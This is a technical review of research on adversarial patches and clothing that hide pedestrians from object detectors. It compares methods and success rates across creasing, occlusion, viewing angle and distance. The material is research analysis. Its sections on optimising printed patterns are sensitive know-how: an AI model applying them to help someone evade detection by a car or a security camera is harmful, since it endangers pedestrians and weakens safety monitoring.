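Guesmi, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DAP*, found a similar loss of attack strength. They used patches from an image-generating network, which look more natural but can take fewer forms. When they included noise, rotation and creases in the optimisation, the attack became weaker, with the detector's average precision rising from 23.43% to 29.82%.

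Their own method changes the patch's pixels directly and uses a simpler model of a crease. The software picks a random point and a direction, then shifts the surrounding pixels that way, moving those near the crease line furthest. In a digital test with these creases, the success rate of an earlier natural-looking patch fell from 89.98% to 30.8%, while the new patch's rate fell by only 8.9 percentage points. But the new patch had been optimised on the same kind of crease used in the test, an advantage it might not have on real cloth.

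The group also printed both patches on T-shirts and filmed one person about 3 m from the camera, who deliberately wrinkled the prints. They report a 65% physical success rate against YOLOv3-tiny, a small version of YOLOv3. The test used one participant and one video per shirt, so it shows that a wrinkled patch can still work but gives little evidence of how often.

### A shirt that did better on camera than in the digital test

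Xue, He and colleagues (2020), in *3D Invisible Cloak*, simulated four effects of wearing a patch: the curve of the body, wrinkles, changes in viewing angle, and objects covering part of the print. They report success rates against YOLOv2 of 86.56% in digital tests, up to 100% in photographs of printed shirts, and up to 77% in video. The higher rate in photographs than in digital tests is unusual, since printing and filming normally weaken a pattern.

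Most of the difference comes from comparing an average with a maximum. The 86.56% is an average over 602 people in the INRIA test photographs. The 100% is the best result for a single combination of place, distance and angle, outdoors at 3 m. At that distance, the average over three angles was 93% outdoors and 95% indoors. At 4 m, it was 69% outdoors and 61% indoors. Across all distances, indoors and outdoors, the shirt succeeded about 82% of the time on average, slightly less than in the digital test.

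Xue and colleagues give three reasons. Many people in the INRIA photographs are so small that the pasted patch is tiny, the simulated cloth effects do not match a flat digital test, and their own photographs show whole people against simpler backgrounds. The first and third reasons mean that the physical test was easier. But the first seems to conflict with their explanation for the shirt's good results at 3 m, which is that most people in the INRIA images stand at about that distance.

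The 77% figure for video is not evidence for the cloth simulation, because the group made both shirts it filmed in motion using only the usual changes of size, rotation, brightness and noise. The evidence for the simulated effects comes from photographs at 3 m and 15°, where the shirt made without them succeeded in 87% of photographs, the shirt made with simulated wrinkles in 94%, and the shirt made with all four effects in 97.5%. When the researchers deliberately creased the shirt made with simulated wrinkles, it still succeeded in 80% of photographs, but they don't report how the shirt made without simulated wrinkles performed when creased.

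They also printed the patch by Thys and colleagues on a shirt, and its best physical success rate was 17%, close to the 18% that Xu and colleagues had measured earlier. The two groups used different shirts, people and cameras, and both found that a patch designed for cardboard rarely works on cloth.

### When an arm or a fold covers part of the pattern

A crossed arm, a bag strap or a deep fold hides part of the pattern completely. Xu and colleagues found that both of their new shirts could fail when a hand covered much of the print. Xue and colleagues put black stickers of increasing size on random parts of their shirt. The shirt still hid the wearer with 20% of the print covered, but failed at 22% and above. They say this is because all parts of the pattern work together.

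*DePatch* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls this dependence self-coupling and attributes it to the way patches are optimised. The software always adjusts the whole patch at once, so each part can come to rely on the others.

In an invented example, a detector gives a person a score of 0.90 and discards boxes below 0.5. Pattern A lowers the score to 0.20 when it is fully visible, but only to 0.80 when any quarter is hidden. Pattern B lowers it by 0.14 for each visible quarter, to 0.34 when complete and 0.48 with one quarter hidden. Optimising only on complete patches would favour A, although B would work better on someone who may cross their arms.

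To favour patterns like B, the software divides the patch into blocks and erases some of them at random at each step. It lets the photograph show through the gaps instead of leaving black squares, which could themselves affect the detector. It also shifts the block borders at random so that no group of pixels always disappears together. The optimisation starts with a few large blocks and moves to smaller ones, gradually erasing a larger share of the patch.

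Cheng and colleagues compared the result with older patterns on INRIA photographs, using YOLOv2. The table gives average precision, so a lower number means a stronger attack:

| Pattern pasted onto each person | Nothing covered | 10% covered | 20% covered | 30% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 96.09 | 96.38 | 95.91 | 95.52 |
| Patch from 2019 | 32.87 | 51.47 | 60.16 | 74.72 |
| Repeating texture from 2022 | 36.52 | 51.72 | 72.47 | 86.88 |
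| DePatch | 20.06 | 22.35 | 27.74 | 45.90 |

Covering a tenth of DePatch hardly weakened it, while covering a tenth of the older patterns raised the detector's precision by 15 to 19 points. DePatch also lost much of its effect when 30% was covered. The method of erasing matters too. When the group used an existing method that removes evenly spaced squares, the patch did worse than with no erasing.

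In the physical tests, three people wore posters on the front of their T-shirts and covered them with one or both hands. DePatch succeeded in 96% of frames with one hand and 81% with two, compared with 69% and 8% for the pattern by Xu and colleagues. The comparison is a little unfair to the older pattern, which was designed for a T-shirt, because the DePatch group copied it from the published paper and tested it as a poster. On clothes printed all over, DePatch's success rate was 100% with one hand and 86% with two, compared with 77% and 55% for the 2022 texture.

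A badly fitting box counts as a success in these rates, and Cheng and colleagues list misplaced person boxes as a limitation of DePatch. The rates may therefore overstate the danger on a road.

### Optimising on photographs and 3D clothes together

Flat photographs show many different people but can't show how a pattern bends around them. A 3D model can, but it usually represents only a few bodies, so *AdvReal* optimises each patch on both. Its 3D figure wears the pattern on shirt and trousers and stands in street scenes from nuScenes, a collection of images recorded by cars. The software adjusts the patch to lower a combined loss:

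$$L=L_{photo}+L_{3D}+\lambda L_{tv}$$

The first two terms measure how confidently the detector finds the people in each kind of image and carry equal weight. The third is a smoothness penalty with weight $\lambda$.

To make folds, the software estimates where the garment is under tension, often near joints, and places control points there. It moves these points at random, within limits meant to prevent impossible stretching. The paper criticises thin plate splines for stretching cloth unrealistically and producing broken surfaces at sharp folds. But its own formula, like thin plate splines, adds up contributions that depend on the distance to each control point. It differs mainly in where the control points lie and how far the cloth may move.

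In digital tests, this fold model helped only modestly, and not in every combination. Adding it alone raised the success rate from 87.45% to 91.56%, but combining it with a technique that randomly varies the detector's internal signals gave 87.01%, slightly less than with neither. The full method reached 93.72%.

Newer work simulates clothing in more detail. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) computes how a shirt and trousers move as the wearer walks, for fabrics of different softness, stiffness and density, while holding the neckline, shoulder seams and waistband in place. *AdvTiles* (2026) optimises camouflage clothing with 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from many small, soft-edged blobs. It reports an average success rate of 86.2% across several detectors.

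Using 3D clothes does not guarantee a strong pattern. Hu and colleagues also optimised their 2023 camouflage texture on 3D models and reported high success rates in their own digital and physical tests, but the same method scored 0% in the digital tests of *AdvReal*. *AdvReal* attributes this to the texture's reliance on fine details, which disappear at longer distances and lower resolution. The gap also shows how strongly a result can depend on how each group renders its test images.

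*AdvReal* reports a 70.13% success rate against YOLOv12 in its digital comparison, though its abstract describes this as a physical result. The lower rates for T-SEA and the 2022 texture come from the same comparison, so none of these figures is evidence about printed clothes.

For the physical tests, people wore long-sleeved tops and trousers carrying fourteen copies of a patch. The researchers photographed each patch 111 times across three distances and ran YOLOv5 on the images. The table gives a selection of the success rates:

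| Pattern on the clothes | Good light: 2 m / 3 m / 4 m | Poor light: 2 m / 3 m / 4 m |
|---|---|---|
| Patch from 2019 | 81% / 35% / 27% | 35% / 13% / 11% |
| T-SEA | 84% / 94% / 81% | 90% / 95% / 98% |
| AdvReal, optimised against YOLOv2 | 81% / 93% / 97% | 94% / 94% / 34% |
| AdvReal, optimised against YOLOv5 | 84% / 95% / 97% | 100% / 100% / 91% |

The new patterns did well in good light, but so did T-SEA, whose method was designed to fool many detectors in digital images rather than to survive folding. The physical tests therefore give little evidence that cloth modelling explains the new patterns' success. In poor light at 4 m, the pattern optimised against YOLOv2 fell to 34%, although the researchers call their results stable. They list no plain clothes in these tests, so it is unclear how often YOLOv5 would have missed the same people without a pattern.

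As in the tests of DePatch, a badly fitting box counted as a success for the attack. This made a large difference in the digital tests against Faster R-CNN, where *AdvReal* succeeded 99.57% of the time when a box needed an overlap of 0.5 to count as a detection, but only 6.71% when 0.1 was enough.

The oldest patch gave the most surprising result. With fourteen copies worn at once, it succeeded in 81% of photographs taken at 2 m in good light. For a single copy on a T-shirt, Xu and colleagues had measured 18% on average, and Xue and colleagues 17% at best. The detectors and filming conditions differed, but the larger patterned area may also have helped, because some of the pattern stays in view when a fold or an arm hides one copy.

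## Viewing angle: from a patch on the chest to a pattern over the whole garment

A print on the chest also goes out of view when its wearer turns. The visible width of a flat card worn on the chest is proportional to the cosine of the viewing angle, which is the horizontal angle between the direction the chest faces and the direction to the camera. The card shows 87% of its full width at 30°, 50% at 60°, and only its edge at 90°.

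A chest curves, so its far side turns away sooner. Suppose, as a simplification, that the torso is a round cylinder and the print reaches 45° around it on each side. The table gives visible widths as a share of the frontal view:

| Viewing angle | Flat card | Curved print, half nearer the camera | Curved print, far half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 30° | 87% | 107% | 66% |
| 60° | 50% | 86% | 19% |

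Viewed from 30° to the side, the two halves of the print no longer match, and beyond 45° the far edge is out of sight. A print that reached 60° around the body would start to disappear at 30°. Real chests are flatter in front and curve more sharply at the sides, where an arm may also cover the cloth.

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of viewing angle with five people who had not appeared in their earlier videos. Their T-shirt worked well up to about 20°, but its success rate dropped sharply at 30°, which they attributed to part of the pattern being out of sight. A flat card turned 30° would look only 13% narrower, so narrowing alone is unlikely to explain the drop. The optimisation may also have contributed, because its usual random changes altered the pattern's size, brightness, contrast, noise and blur, but not the viewing angle. It included turned bodies only through the checkerboard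 videos.

A print that works only within 20° of either side of straight ahead covers a ninth of all viewing angles around the wearer, and the other angles matter more on a road. A pedestrian crossing in front of a car mostly shows it their side, at a viewing angle near 90°, while someone walking along the road shows it their chest or back. A print that works only from the front therefore does little to hide a person who is crossing.

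### A texture that works in pieces

In their 2022 study, Hu and colleagues explain why repeating the patch all over the shirt only partly works. From most angles the camera captures pieces of several copies, and a piece has less effect than a whole patch. They call this the segment-missing problem. Their alternative, AdvTexture, is a texture from which any large enough piece should work by itself.

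They demonstrated the problem in a digital test with YOLOv2 on the INRIA photographs. The table gives average precision (AP), so a lower number means a stronger attack. The clean images score 100 by construction:

| What the software pasted onto each person | AP |
|---|---|
| Random colours | 96.3 |
| Patch from 2019, whole | 35.2 |
| Patch from 2019, tiled and then cut out at random | 82.7 |
| Large non-repeating texture, cut out at random | 85.5 |
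| AdvTexture, cut out at random | 36.2 |

Random cuts took away most of the 2019 patch's effect, while random pieces of AdvTexture worked about as well as the whole 2019 patch. The method has three steps:

1. The software trains a generator, a network that turns random numbers into patches. The training rewards patches that lower the detector's scores, and also rewards the generator for producing different patches from different numbers. Every layer applies the same small filters at every position. The generator can therefore learn on small patches and later produce a texture of any size, with each part made in the same way.
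2. The software freezes the generator and searches for the best small block of input numbers. At each step it cuts out a piece of the block at a random position. A cut that runs over the right edge continues at the left, and one that runs over the bottom continues at the top, as in a video game where a character leaves the screen on one side and returns on the other. The researchers call this toroidal cropping, because joining both pairs of edges turns a sheet into a torus, the shape of a doughnut.
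3. Copies of the finished block, laid side by side, go through the generator and become a continuous texture. A tailor then sews garments from the printed cloth.

Because of the wrap-around cut, the visible piece of the pattern resembles one already tried during optimisation, wherever a tailor starts a sleeve or hem. The repeating block also keeps the search space small. When the researchers directly optimised a large texture, six times as wide as the pieces they cut from it, it did little better than random colours.

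In the physical test, three people turned slowly 2 m from the camera, indoors and outdoors, which gave 192 frames per garment. The AdvTexture T-shirt hid its wearer from YOLOv2 in nearly every frame taken from directly in front or behind, even at low confidence thresholds. It did worse near 90° and 270°, where the camera captured less of the cloth. Single patches worked only from the front, and tiled versions of the same patches had success rates below 50% at almost every angle. Over the whole turn, YOLOv2's average precision was 99.5 against the 2019 patch and 35.9 against AdvTexture.

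The amount of cloth also mattered. A dress succeeded in 89.3% of frames, a T-shirt in 77.1% and a skirt in 28.7%, while random colours reached 9.2%. The skirt probably did worse because the torso was still in ordinary clothes. The 77.1% for the T-shirt matches the indoor result in the supplement by Hu and colleagues, who measured 71.4% outdoors and 74.3% overall. T-shirts optimised against other detectors reached 85.5% on Mask R-CNN and 93.0% on Faster R-CNN, both two-stage detectors.

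All these rates use an overlap threshold of 0.5, so some apparent successes may be frames in which the detector placed a badly fitting box on the person.

### Tracing the error back to the cloth

AdvTexture is optimised without a 3D body model. The software pastes flat pieces of the texture onto photographs, and the texture has to work wherever a piece ends up on the garment. The researchers considered rendering a 3D model of a dressed person from several sides, but decided against it because renderers could not imitate how cloth naturally deforms. They cited earlier work in which adversarial logos wrapped around 3D bodies succeeded less often on bodies they had not been optimised for. A year later, several of the same researchers did use 3D rendering.

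In such a method, a mesh of small triangles represents the body and clothes. A flat image called the texture map stores the colours of the clothes, laid out like the pieces of a sewing pattern. For each pixel of the camera image, the software follows the line of sight to the first triangle it meets, finds the matching point on the texture map and copies its colour. It then places the rendered person in front of a photograph and runs the detector on the combined image.

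To improve the pattern, the software goes through these steps in reverse. It calculates how each pixel affected the detector's score, then passes that information to the point on the texture map that supplied the pixel's colour. A frontal view changes the pattern on the chest, a rear view changes the back, and an oblique view changes parts of both, so many views together correct a single texture from every side.

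Ordinary rendering interferes with this reverse calculation because a line of sight either meets a triangle or misses it. A tiny movement can therefore make a pixel's colour jump, and a jump has no useful gradient. *Can 3D Adversarial Logos Cloak Humans?* (2020) identifies such discrete steps as the obstacle in the two most common rendering methods. Differentiable renderers use smooth approximations instead, so the software can edit a texture as gradually as it edits a flat patch.

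### Camouflage from a few colours

The 2023 camouflage clothing by Hu and colleagues, called AdvCaT, combines 3D rendering with a restriction on appearance. The pattern has to look like digital camouflage, the kind made of small rectangular blocks in a few colours. The software scatters control points over the texture map and assigns each to one colour. At a place $x$ on the cloth, each colour $i$ has a weight and a probability:

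$$w_i(x)=\sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right),\qquad p_i(x)=\frac{w_i(x)}{\sum_k w_k(x)}$$

Here $b_{ij}$ is the position of the $j$-th control point of colour $i$, and $\alpha$ sets how gradually one colour changes to another. If the only points near a location are a green one at distance $\alpha$ and a brown one at twice that distance, their weights are 0.37 and 0.14, and the location has a 73% probability of becoming green. The optimisation moves the control points, which reshapes the coloured areas without introducing new colours. Another term in the loss pushes points of the same colour apart, because crowded points would produce tiny specks.

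The software renders the person more often from angles where the detector still gives them a high score. This makes it less likely that the pattern works well on average but fails completely from one side.

The front and back of a shirt meet at the side seam but lie apart on the texture map, so shifting the colours across this map would push the empty space between the pieces onto the shirt. The group therefore made a second map, on which points that are neighbours on the shirt are also neighbours. The software deforms the pattern on the second map and transfers the result back to the first, which keeps the true proportions of the cloth.

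Three actors wore the printed shirt and trousers and turned in a circle 3 m from the camera. AdvCaT hid them from Faster R-CNN in 85.94% of 192 frames, with almost the same result indoors and outdoors. Clothes made with the same method but without simulated deformation hid them in only 19.27% of frames, and random camouflage in 0%. Rendering from all sides is therefore not enough if the texture fits only one rigid body. All three actors were between 175 and 178 cm tall, so the test provides little evidence about other builds.

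A box needed an overlap of only 0.1 to count as a detection, a stricter rule for the attacker than in the AdvTexture test. In digital tests averaged over 37 viewing angles, separately optimised patterns succeeded in 99.36% of images against Faster R-CNN, 94.53% against YOLOv3 and 88.77% against Deformable DETR, a transformer-based detector. Random camouflage succeeded in less than 6% of images against each detector.

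*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports what happens when researchers use the same rendering method but drop the camouflage. Its software can change every pixel of the texture map freely. It also shifts the whole texture slightly at random, because a print never sits in quite the same place on two bodies. The table compares the all-round physical tests against Faster R-CNN:

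| Clothes | Wearers and distance | Overlap needed for a detection | Success over the full turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvTexture T-shirt | 3 at 2 m | 0.5 | 93.0% |
| AdvCaT shirt and trousers | 3 at 3 m | 0.1 | 85.9% |
| Shirt and trousers with unrestricted colours | 2 at 4 m | 0.5 | 96.1% |

The unrestricted pattern did best, but under a more lenient rule than AdvCaT, so the ten-point gap does not measure how much effectiveness a pattern loses by looking like camouflage. When the researchers ran the same footage of unrestricted clothes through detectors with added defences, most defences worked best near 90°, probably because the side of a body shows so little cloth. Both AdvTexture and this later outfit are thus weakest from the side, which is the view a crossing pedestrian presents.

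A newer paper, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), covers a wider range, with five volunteers filmed from every side at 2 to 15 m. It studies detectors that combine colour and thermal images.

### People who do more than turn on the spot

Li, Liang and Xiao (2025), in *UV-Attack*, criticise AdvCaT and AdvTexture for assuming that the wearer turns slowly in a circle, which changes the viewing angle but hardly changes the posture. They model each person with a neural radiance field, a network that stores colour and density throughout a space and can render it from any viewpoint. Their version outputs a map that links each pixel of the person to a point on the clothing, so they can change the texture without retraining the network. During optimisation, they sample random postures and camera positions and minimise the average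 detection score over all of them.

In tests with varied postures against a two-stage detector, Li and colleagues report a success rate of 92.7% for their pattern and 28.5% for AdvCaT. When freely moving people wore printed clothes, the rates were 85% and 25%. The 25% is far below the 85.94% reported in AdvCaT's original tests on people turning in place. Posture is a plausible reason for the gap, but the people, the filming and the copy of the pattern also differed. Success from all sides on a person turning in place therefore doesn't show that a pattern will work on someone who walks, bends or swings their arms.

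### Camouflage from tiles

*AdvTiles*, from August 2026, keeps the camouflage look but gives the optimisation more control over detail. In AdvCaT, moving one control point shifts the borders of the surrounding areas. *AdvTiles* instead builds the texture from a collection of small square tiles, each with its own arrangement of coloured areas. The software adjusts two things together:

- the tiles themselves, by moving their coloured areas, changing the areas' sizes and making the borders sharper or more irregular;
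- the layout, by choosing which tile goes into each cell of a grid.

Choosing a tile is all-or-nothing, so it again has no useful gradient. The software places one tile in each cell when it renders the image, but uses the tiles' probabilities when it calculates the gradient. The loss favours patterns that lower the detector's score, use many different tiles, and have matching edges and continuous colours where tiles meet. The optimisation changes only the clothes' colours, not the shape of the 3D body.

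The researchers placed this body in street scenes from nuScenes, altered to imitate sun, rain, dusk and night. They optimised patterns against ten detectors: YOLOv5, YOLOv8, YOLOv13, YOLO26, RetinaNet, FCOS, SSD, Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR and Conditional DETR. The next table gives digital success rates by horizontal viewing angle, from a test series with simulated distances of 3 to 9 m:

| Pattern | 0° | 45° | 90° | 135° | 180° | 270° |
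|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random camouflage | 24.0% | 14.1% | 49.3% | 29.5% | 37.6% | 48.4% |
| Patch from 2019 | 6.1% | 2.9% | 26.0% | 11.8% | 16.8% | 35.2% |
| AdvTexture | 48.9% | 39.1% | 45.6% | 49.8% | 52.4% | 46.0% |
| AdvCaT | 49.0% | 19.6% | 77.0% | 37.2% | 44.9% | 66.5% |
| AdvTiles | 98.3% | 97.3% | 96.1% | 95.2% | 99.7% | 98.6% |

Unoptimised random camouflage "succeeded" in almost half of the side views, so the detector often missed the rendered person from the side without any attack. This explains much of AdvCaT's apparent strength at 90°, whereas *AdvTiles* stays far above this baseline at every angle.

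In the physical test, *AdvTiles* succeeded in more than 90% of frames at most angles around the body, while AdvCaT's success rate fluctuated widely. Ordinary camouflage had almost no effect, so the detector's trouble with side views did not appear with real people. The main text doesn't give the number of wearers or the filming distance, so the 90% is hard to compare with the earlier results at 2, 3 and 4 m.

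### How much of the effect comes from coverage

The angle table also favours *AdvTiles* in one respect. It covers the whole outfit, while the 2019 patch and AdvTexture appear there without tiling, although AdvTexture was designed to repeat across a garment. A separate digital comparison against YOLOv5 includes both versions:

| Pattern | Success as a single patch | Success when repeated over all the clothes |
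|---|---|---|
| Patch from 2019 | 12.6% | 62.1% |
| AdvTexture | 39.1% | 96.9% |
| T-SEA | 41.2% | 94.6% |
| AdvReal | 72.5% | 97.2% |

In the same comparison, *AdvTiles* reached 97.5%, AdvCaT 73.6% and random camouflage 12.8%. Three of the four older patterns came within three points of *AdvTiles* once they covered all the clothes. Most of the success therefore seems to come from coverage, with the design of *AdvTiles* adding little strength. Its main contribution is that it reaches this level with a pattern that resembles camouflage.

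Patterns with equal success rates can still differ in how many wrong "person" boxes they leave, and a car might brake for some of those boxes. The paper's precision and recall figures imply roughly 30 wrong boxes for every 100 wearers with the repeated AdvReal pattern and about 8 with *AdvTiles*.

Covering a large area of the garment also makes the pattern harder for defences to remove, but it makes the wearer easier for people to notice. A patch that looks like a dog's head is unremarkable on the front of a T-shirt, as Hu and colleagues point out, but the same head repeated over every part of the shirt looks odd.

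### What "natural-looking" means

In these papers, a natural-looking pattern is one that resembles clothing people already wear. It does not have to blend into the background, as military camouflage should. AdvCaT uses camouflage mainly because it is common in everyday clothes. Loosening the constraints on the pattern made the attack stronger but made the pattern look less like camouflage, so the final design is a compromise between attack strength and resemblance to camouflage.

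Ninety-three participants, aged 18 to 57, also rated eight pictures of the same virtual T-shirt in different patterns, from 1 (not natural at all) to 7 (very natural). The AdvCaT pattern for Faster R-CNN averaged 4.89, significantly higher than all five other adversarial patterns. The two ordinary patterns scored 6.08 and 5.05.

The ratings support the claim that AdvCaT looks more ordinary than its predecessors, but not that it would go unnoticed. Participants judged a picture of a T-shirt, whereas the physical attack used a matching shirt and trousers, and no one tested whether passers-by would notice the wearer in a street.

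Later papers rely more on their designers' judgement of how natural a pattern looks. The main text of *AdvTiles* describes its camouflage as natural but reports no human ratings. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* starts from pictures of real patterned garments and optimises them for cameras in every horizontal direction. Its designers picked Southeast Asian styles because these still looked plausible to them after optimisation.

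A guard watching a security monitor may notice a strange outfit even if the software fails to detect the person wearing it. On the road, an attentive driver can see a pedestrian whatever their clothes look like, and a robotaxi has no driver to notice that the clothes are strange. Whether the clothes look ordinary matters on the road mainly because people are more likely to wear ordinary-looking clothes every day, perhaps without knowing what the pattern does.

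## Distance: how few pixels of the pattern reach the detector

In most of the clothing tests so far, the camera was only 2 to 4 m from the wearer. A car has to detect a pedestrian from much farther away if it is to stop in time, and at that range the pattern covers far fewer pixels. The pinhole model, which treats the camera's lens as a tiny hole, shows how many. Light from the two ends of an object crosses in the hole and spreads out again behind it, so the object and its image belong to two triangles of the same shape. Wang and colleagues use this relation for stop signs, and it holds equally for a shirt:

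$$\frac{s}{f}=\frac{L}{D}\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{f\,L}{D}$$

Here $L$ is the object's real size, $D$ its distance, $f$ the camera's focal length and $s$ the size of the image. If $f$ is in pixels, so is $s$. Doubling the distance halves the pattern's width and height in the image and leaves it with a quarter of its pixels.

The next table uses a hypothetical camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a frame 1,920 pixels wide. The last column assumes that software shrinks the frame to a width of 416 pixels before the detector processes it. Xu and colleagues resized their videos to 416 × 416.

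| Distance | Width of a 40 cm patch | Pixels in the patch | Width after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m | 100 pixels | 10,000 | 22 pixels |
| 7 m | 57 pixels | about 3,300 | 12 pixels |
| 15 m | 27 pixels | about 700 | 6 pixels |
| 40 m | 10 pixels | 100 | 2 pixels |

A person 1.7 m tall at 15 m is 113 pixels high in this frame, or 25 after shrinking. Twenty-five pixels may be enough for a detector to recognise the outline of a body, but the patch has become a few coloured dots. The pattern can therefore stop working well before the person is too far away to detect.

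A distance in metres means little unless we also know the camera and the size of the print. With twice the focal length, the same patch would cover as many pixels at 14 m as it does here at 7 m. Most researchers film with phones, so their distances don't apply directly to a car's camera.

### What blur, haze and resizing remove

With the invented camera, one pixel covers 0.4 cm of cloth at 4 m and 1.5 cm at 15 m. In the shrunken image, one pixel covers about 7 cm at 15 m. If the shirt has black and white stripes 1 cm wide, the camera can separate them at 4 m, but at 15 m each pixel of the shrunken image mixes several stripes into grey. Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* that this mixing happens both when the camera moves away and when software resizes an image. The mixing removes fine detail that the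 attack may depend on.

Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Full-Distance Evasion of Pedestrian Detectors in the Physical World*, a different group from the one behind DePatch, describe three further changes:

- Air, dust and moisture scatter some of the light from the object and add light from the sky, so distant colours shift towards the colour of the sky.
- The camera blurs the image on purpose. Without blur, fine stripes could appear as broad false ones, an error called aliasing. An optical filter therefore spreads the light slightly, and each sensor element averages whatever falls on it. The blur stays the same size while the patch shrinks, so it destroys a larger share of a distant patch.
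- The camera's software then adjusts contrast, sharpness and colour to make the picture more attractive.

Resizing images to the detector's input size shrinks driving images more than the photographs on which researchers usually optimise patches. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured an average size of about 630 × 650 pixels for INRIA and widths between about 1,230 and 1,920 pixels for seven collections of driving images. If a pedestrian is 300 pixels tall in both kinds of image and the detector takes input 640 pixels wide, the pedestrian stays almost 300 pixels tall in the INRIA photograph but shrinks to 100 in a frame 1,920 pixels wide.

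Cao and colleagues imitated this by adding an empty border to half of the photographs during optimisation, enlarging the photographs to 1,920 × 1,920 pixels but not the people in them. They also changed the loss. In digital tests on the driving images, their patch optimised against YOLOv2 hid at least one person completely from detection in 48% of images on average, compared with 36% for T-SEA. These figures don't separate the effects of the border and the new loss. An image with several pedestrians also gives the attack several chances to succeed, so 48% is not the chance that any one person goes undetected.

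### The distances researchers have tested

Xu and colleagues found that their T-shirt worked well up to about 4 m, and that beyond 7 m the camera could no longer capture the pattern clearly. This fits the example above, where a 40 cm print at 7 m is 12 pixels wide after shrinking.

*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, from April 2026, covered a much narrower range of distances. It tested a printed patch 24 cm square at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 m, with the wearer facing the camera or turned 30° to either side. The patch worked best from the front and at 1 to 1.5 m, and the researchers concluded that it tolerates changes in distance. But they classed 1.5 m as far range for surveillance, and a moving car that close to a pedestrian is near to hitting them. Each combination of distance and angle also had only 20 trials, so one different outcome would change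 its success rate by five percentage points.

*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, a 2025 benchmark, covers somewhat longer distances. It contains footage of 30 printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 m, under five light levels and from angles up to 90° on either side. Undefended detectors remained vulnerable across these conditions. However, the benchmark has only 540 frames, or 18 per patch, which is too few to show how any one patch weakens with distance.

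Better measurements of the decline come from signs and household objects. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) fixed printed patches to three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder, and took about 300 photographs of each. The patches were meant to make a classifier give the object a label the attacker chose. In photographs taken from within 15° of straight ahead, they succeeded 61% of the time at 1 to 3 m and 25% of the time beyond 3 m.

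Yuan and Zhang also rebuilt each scene in 3D from photographs and rendered the patch at the same camera positions. For frontal views beyond 3 m, the rebuilt scenes overestimated the patch's success rate, giving 42% compared with 25% in real photographs. Pasting a flat, suitably distorted patch into the image underestimated it, giving 14%. They suspect that small errors in the 3D model matter more when the object covers few pixels, and they relied mainly on nearer views in their larger tests.

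### Misses that would have happened anyway

A detector is unlikely to give a blurred object the attacker's chosen label by accident, so success in that test falls as the image gets worse. A hiding attack, however, can seem to grow stronger with distance even as the pattern fades, because its attack success rate (ASR) includes distant people and signs that the detector would have missed anyway.

Yuan and Zhang correct for this with the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the pattern minus the failure rate without it. For the stop-sign videos by Wang and colleagues, the attack gain on YOLOv2 varied with distance as follows:

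| Distance | Unaltered sign missed | Altered sign missed (ASR) | Attack gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–5 m | 0% | 41.8% | 41.8 |
| 5–10 m | 0% | 10.0% | 10.0 |
| 10–15 m | 28.7% | 23.8% | −4.9 |
| 15–20 m | 68.7% | 65.4% | −3.3 |
| 20–25 m | 100% | 99.9% | −0.1 |

The 65.4% success rate at 15 to 20 m is not evidence that the attack worked, because YOLOv2 missed the ordinary sign slightly more often. The attack made a difference only within 10 m, yet its highest success rates came beyond 15 m. The small negative values probably reflect differences between the videos, since there is no obvious reason for the stickers to make a sign easier to find.

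The correction doesn't always remove the effect. At 20 to 25 m, YOLOv3 detected the unaltered sign in 80.1% of frames but a sign carrying an attack designed for YOLOv3 in only 38.2%, a drop of about 42 points. YOLOv2 could not detect even the unaltered sign at that distance.

The same group later pasted an adversarial T-shirt pattern, made with the method of Xu and colleagues, into their own videos of a person. YOLOv2 missed the wearer in 0% of frames at 5 to 10 m, 31.3% at 10 to 15 m and 86.1% at 15 to 20 m. Xu and colleagues, by contrast, had found that their shirt worked best up close. The group gave no miss rate for the same person in ordinary clothes, so the rise may only reflect YOLOv2's difficulty detecting distant pedestrians. A pasted pattern also avoids some of the blur and haze that would weaken a printed one.

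A detector may miss a person even without the pattern, and counting that miss would overstate the attack's success. Xu and colleagues guarded against this in their main tests by including a companion in ordinary clothes. Cao and colleagues instead treat the detector's own boxes on the clean image as the ground truth, so a person it had already missed can't count as a success.

If a detector already misses the pedestrian in 70% of clean frames, even a perfect attack can raise the miss rate by only 30 percentage points. A small increase at long range may therefore mean that the pattern is weak, or that the detector was already missing the pedestrian in most frames without it.

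### Making one pattern work near and far

Earlier methods simulated distance by shrinking the pattern to fit a smaller person in the photograph. Cheng and colleagues compared these simulations with photographs of real prints and found that the two looked less alike as distance grew. They believed the patterns worked poorly at long range partly because the software had optimised them using these inaccurate simulations.

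They built a converter that makes a close-up image look as if the camera had taken it from farther away. It first adds haze. For an object image $I$, a sky colour $P_{sky}$ and a distance $d$, the result is

$$I_d=I\,e^{-\beta d}+P_{sky}\left(1-e^{-\beta d}\right)$$

The value $\beta$ depends on the air and is higher on a hazy day. If $e^{-\beta d}$ is 0.8, each pixel keeps 80% of its own colour and takes 20% from the sky. The converter then applies the blur of the optical filter and shrinks the image by combining neighbouring pixels, as a sensor would. The blur has to come first because shrinking could otherwise create false stripes that no later blur would remove. Finally, the converter makes eight colour and sharpness adjustments that imitate the camera's software.

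The converter has only 15 adjustable values, so a small set of photographs was enough to fit it. The group printed 45 images and photographed them at seven distances from 4 to 40 m over five days. On nine other images, the converter's error stayed near 0.11 at every distance, while the error from plain shrinking rose to about 0.16.

A realistic simulation exposed another problem, which is that the most effective pattern may depend on distance. Close up, both the broad shapes and the fine texture of a pattern can influence the detector. Far away, only the broad shapes remain, and different shapes may work best. In digital tests, two patches with different random starting points became specialised, one for short distances and the other for long ones. Their average success rates were 56% and 43%.

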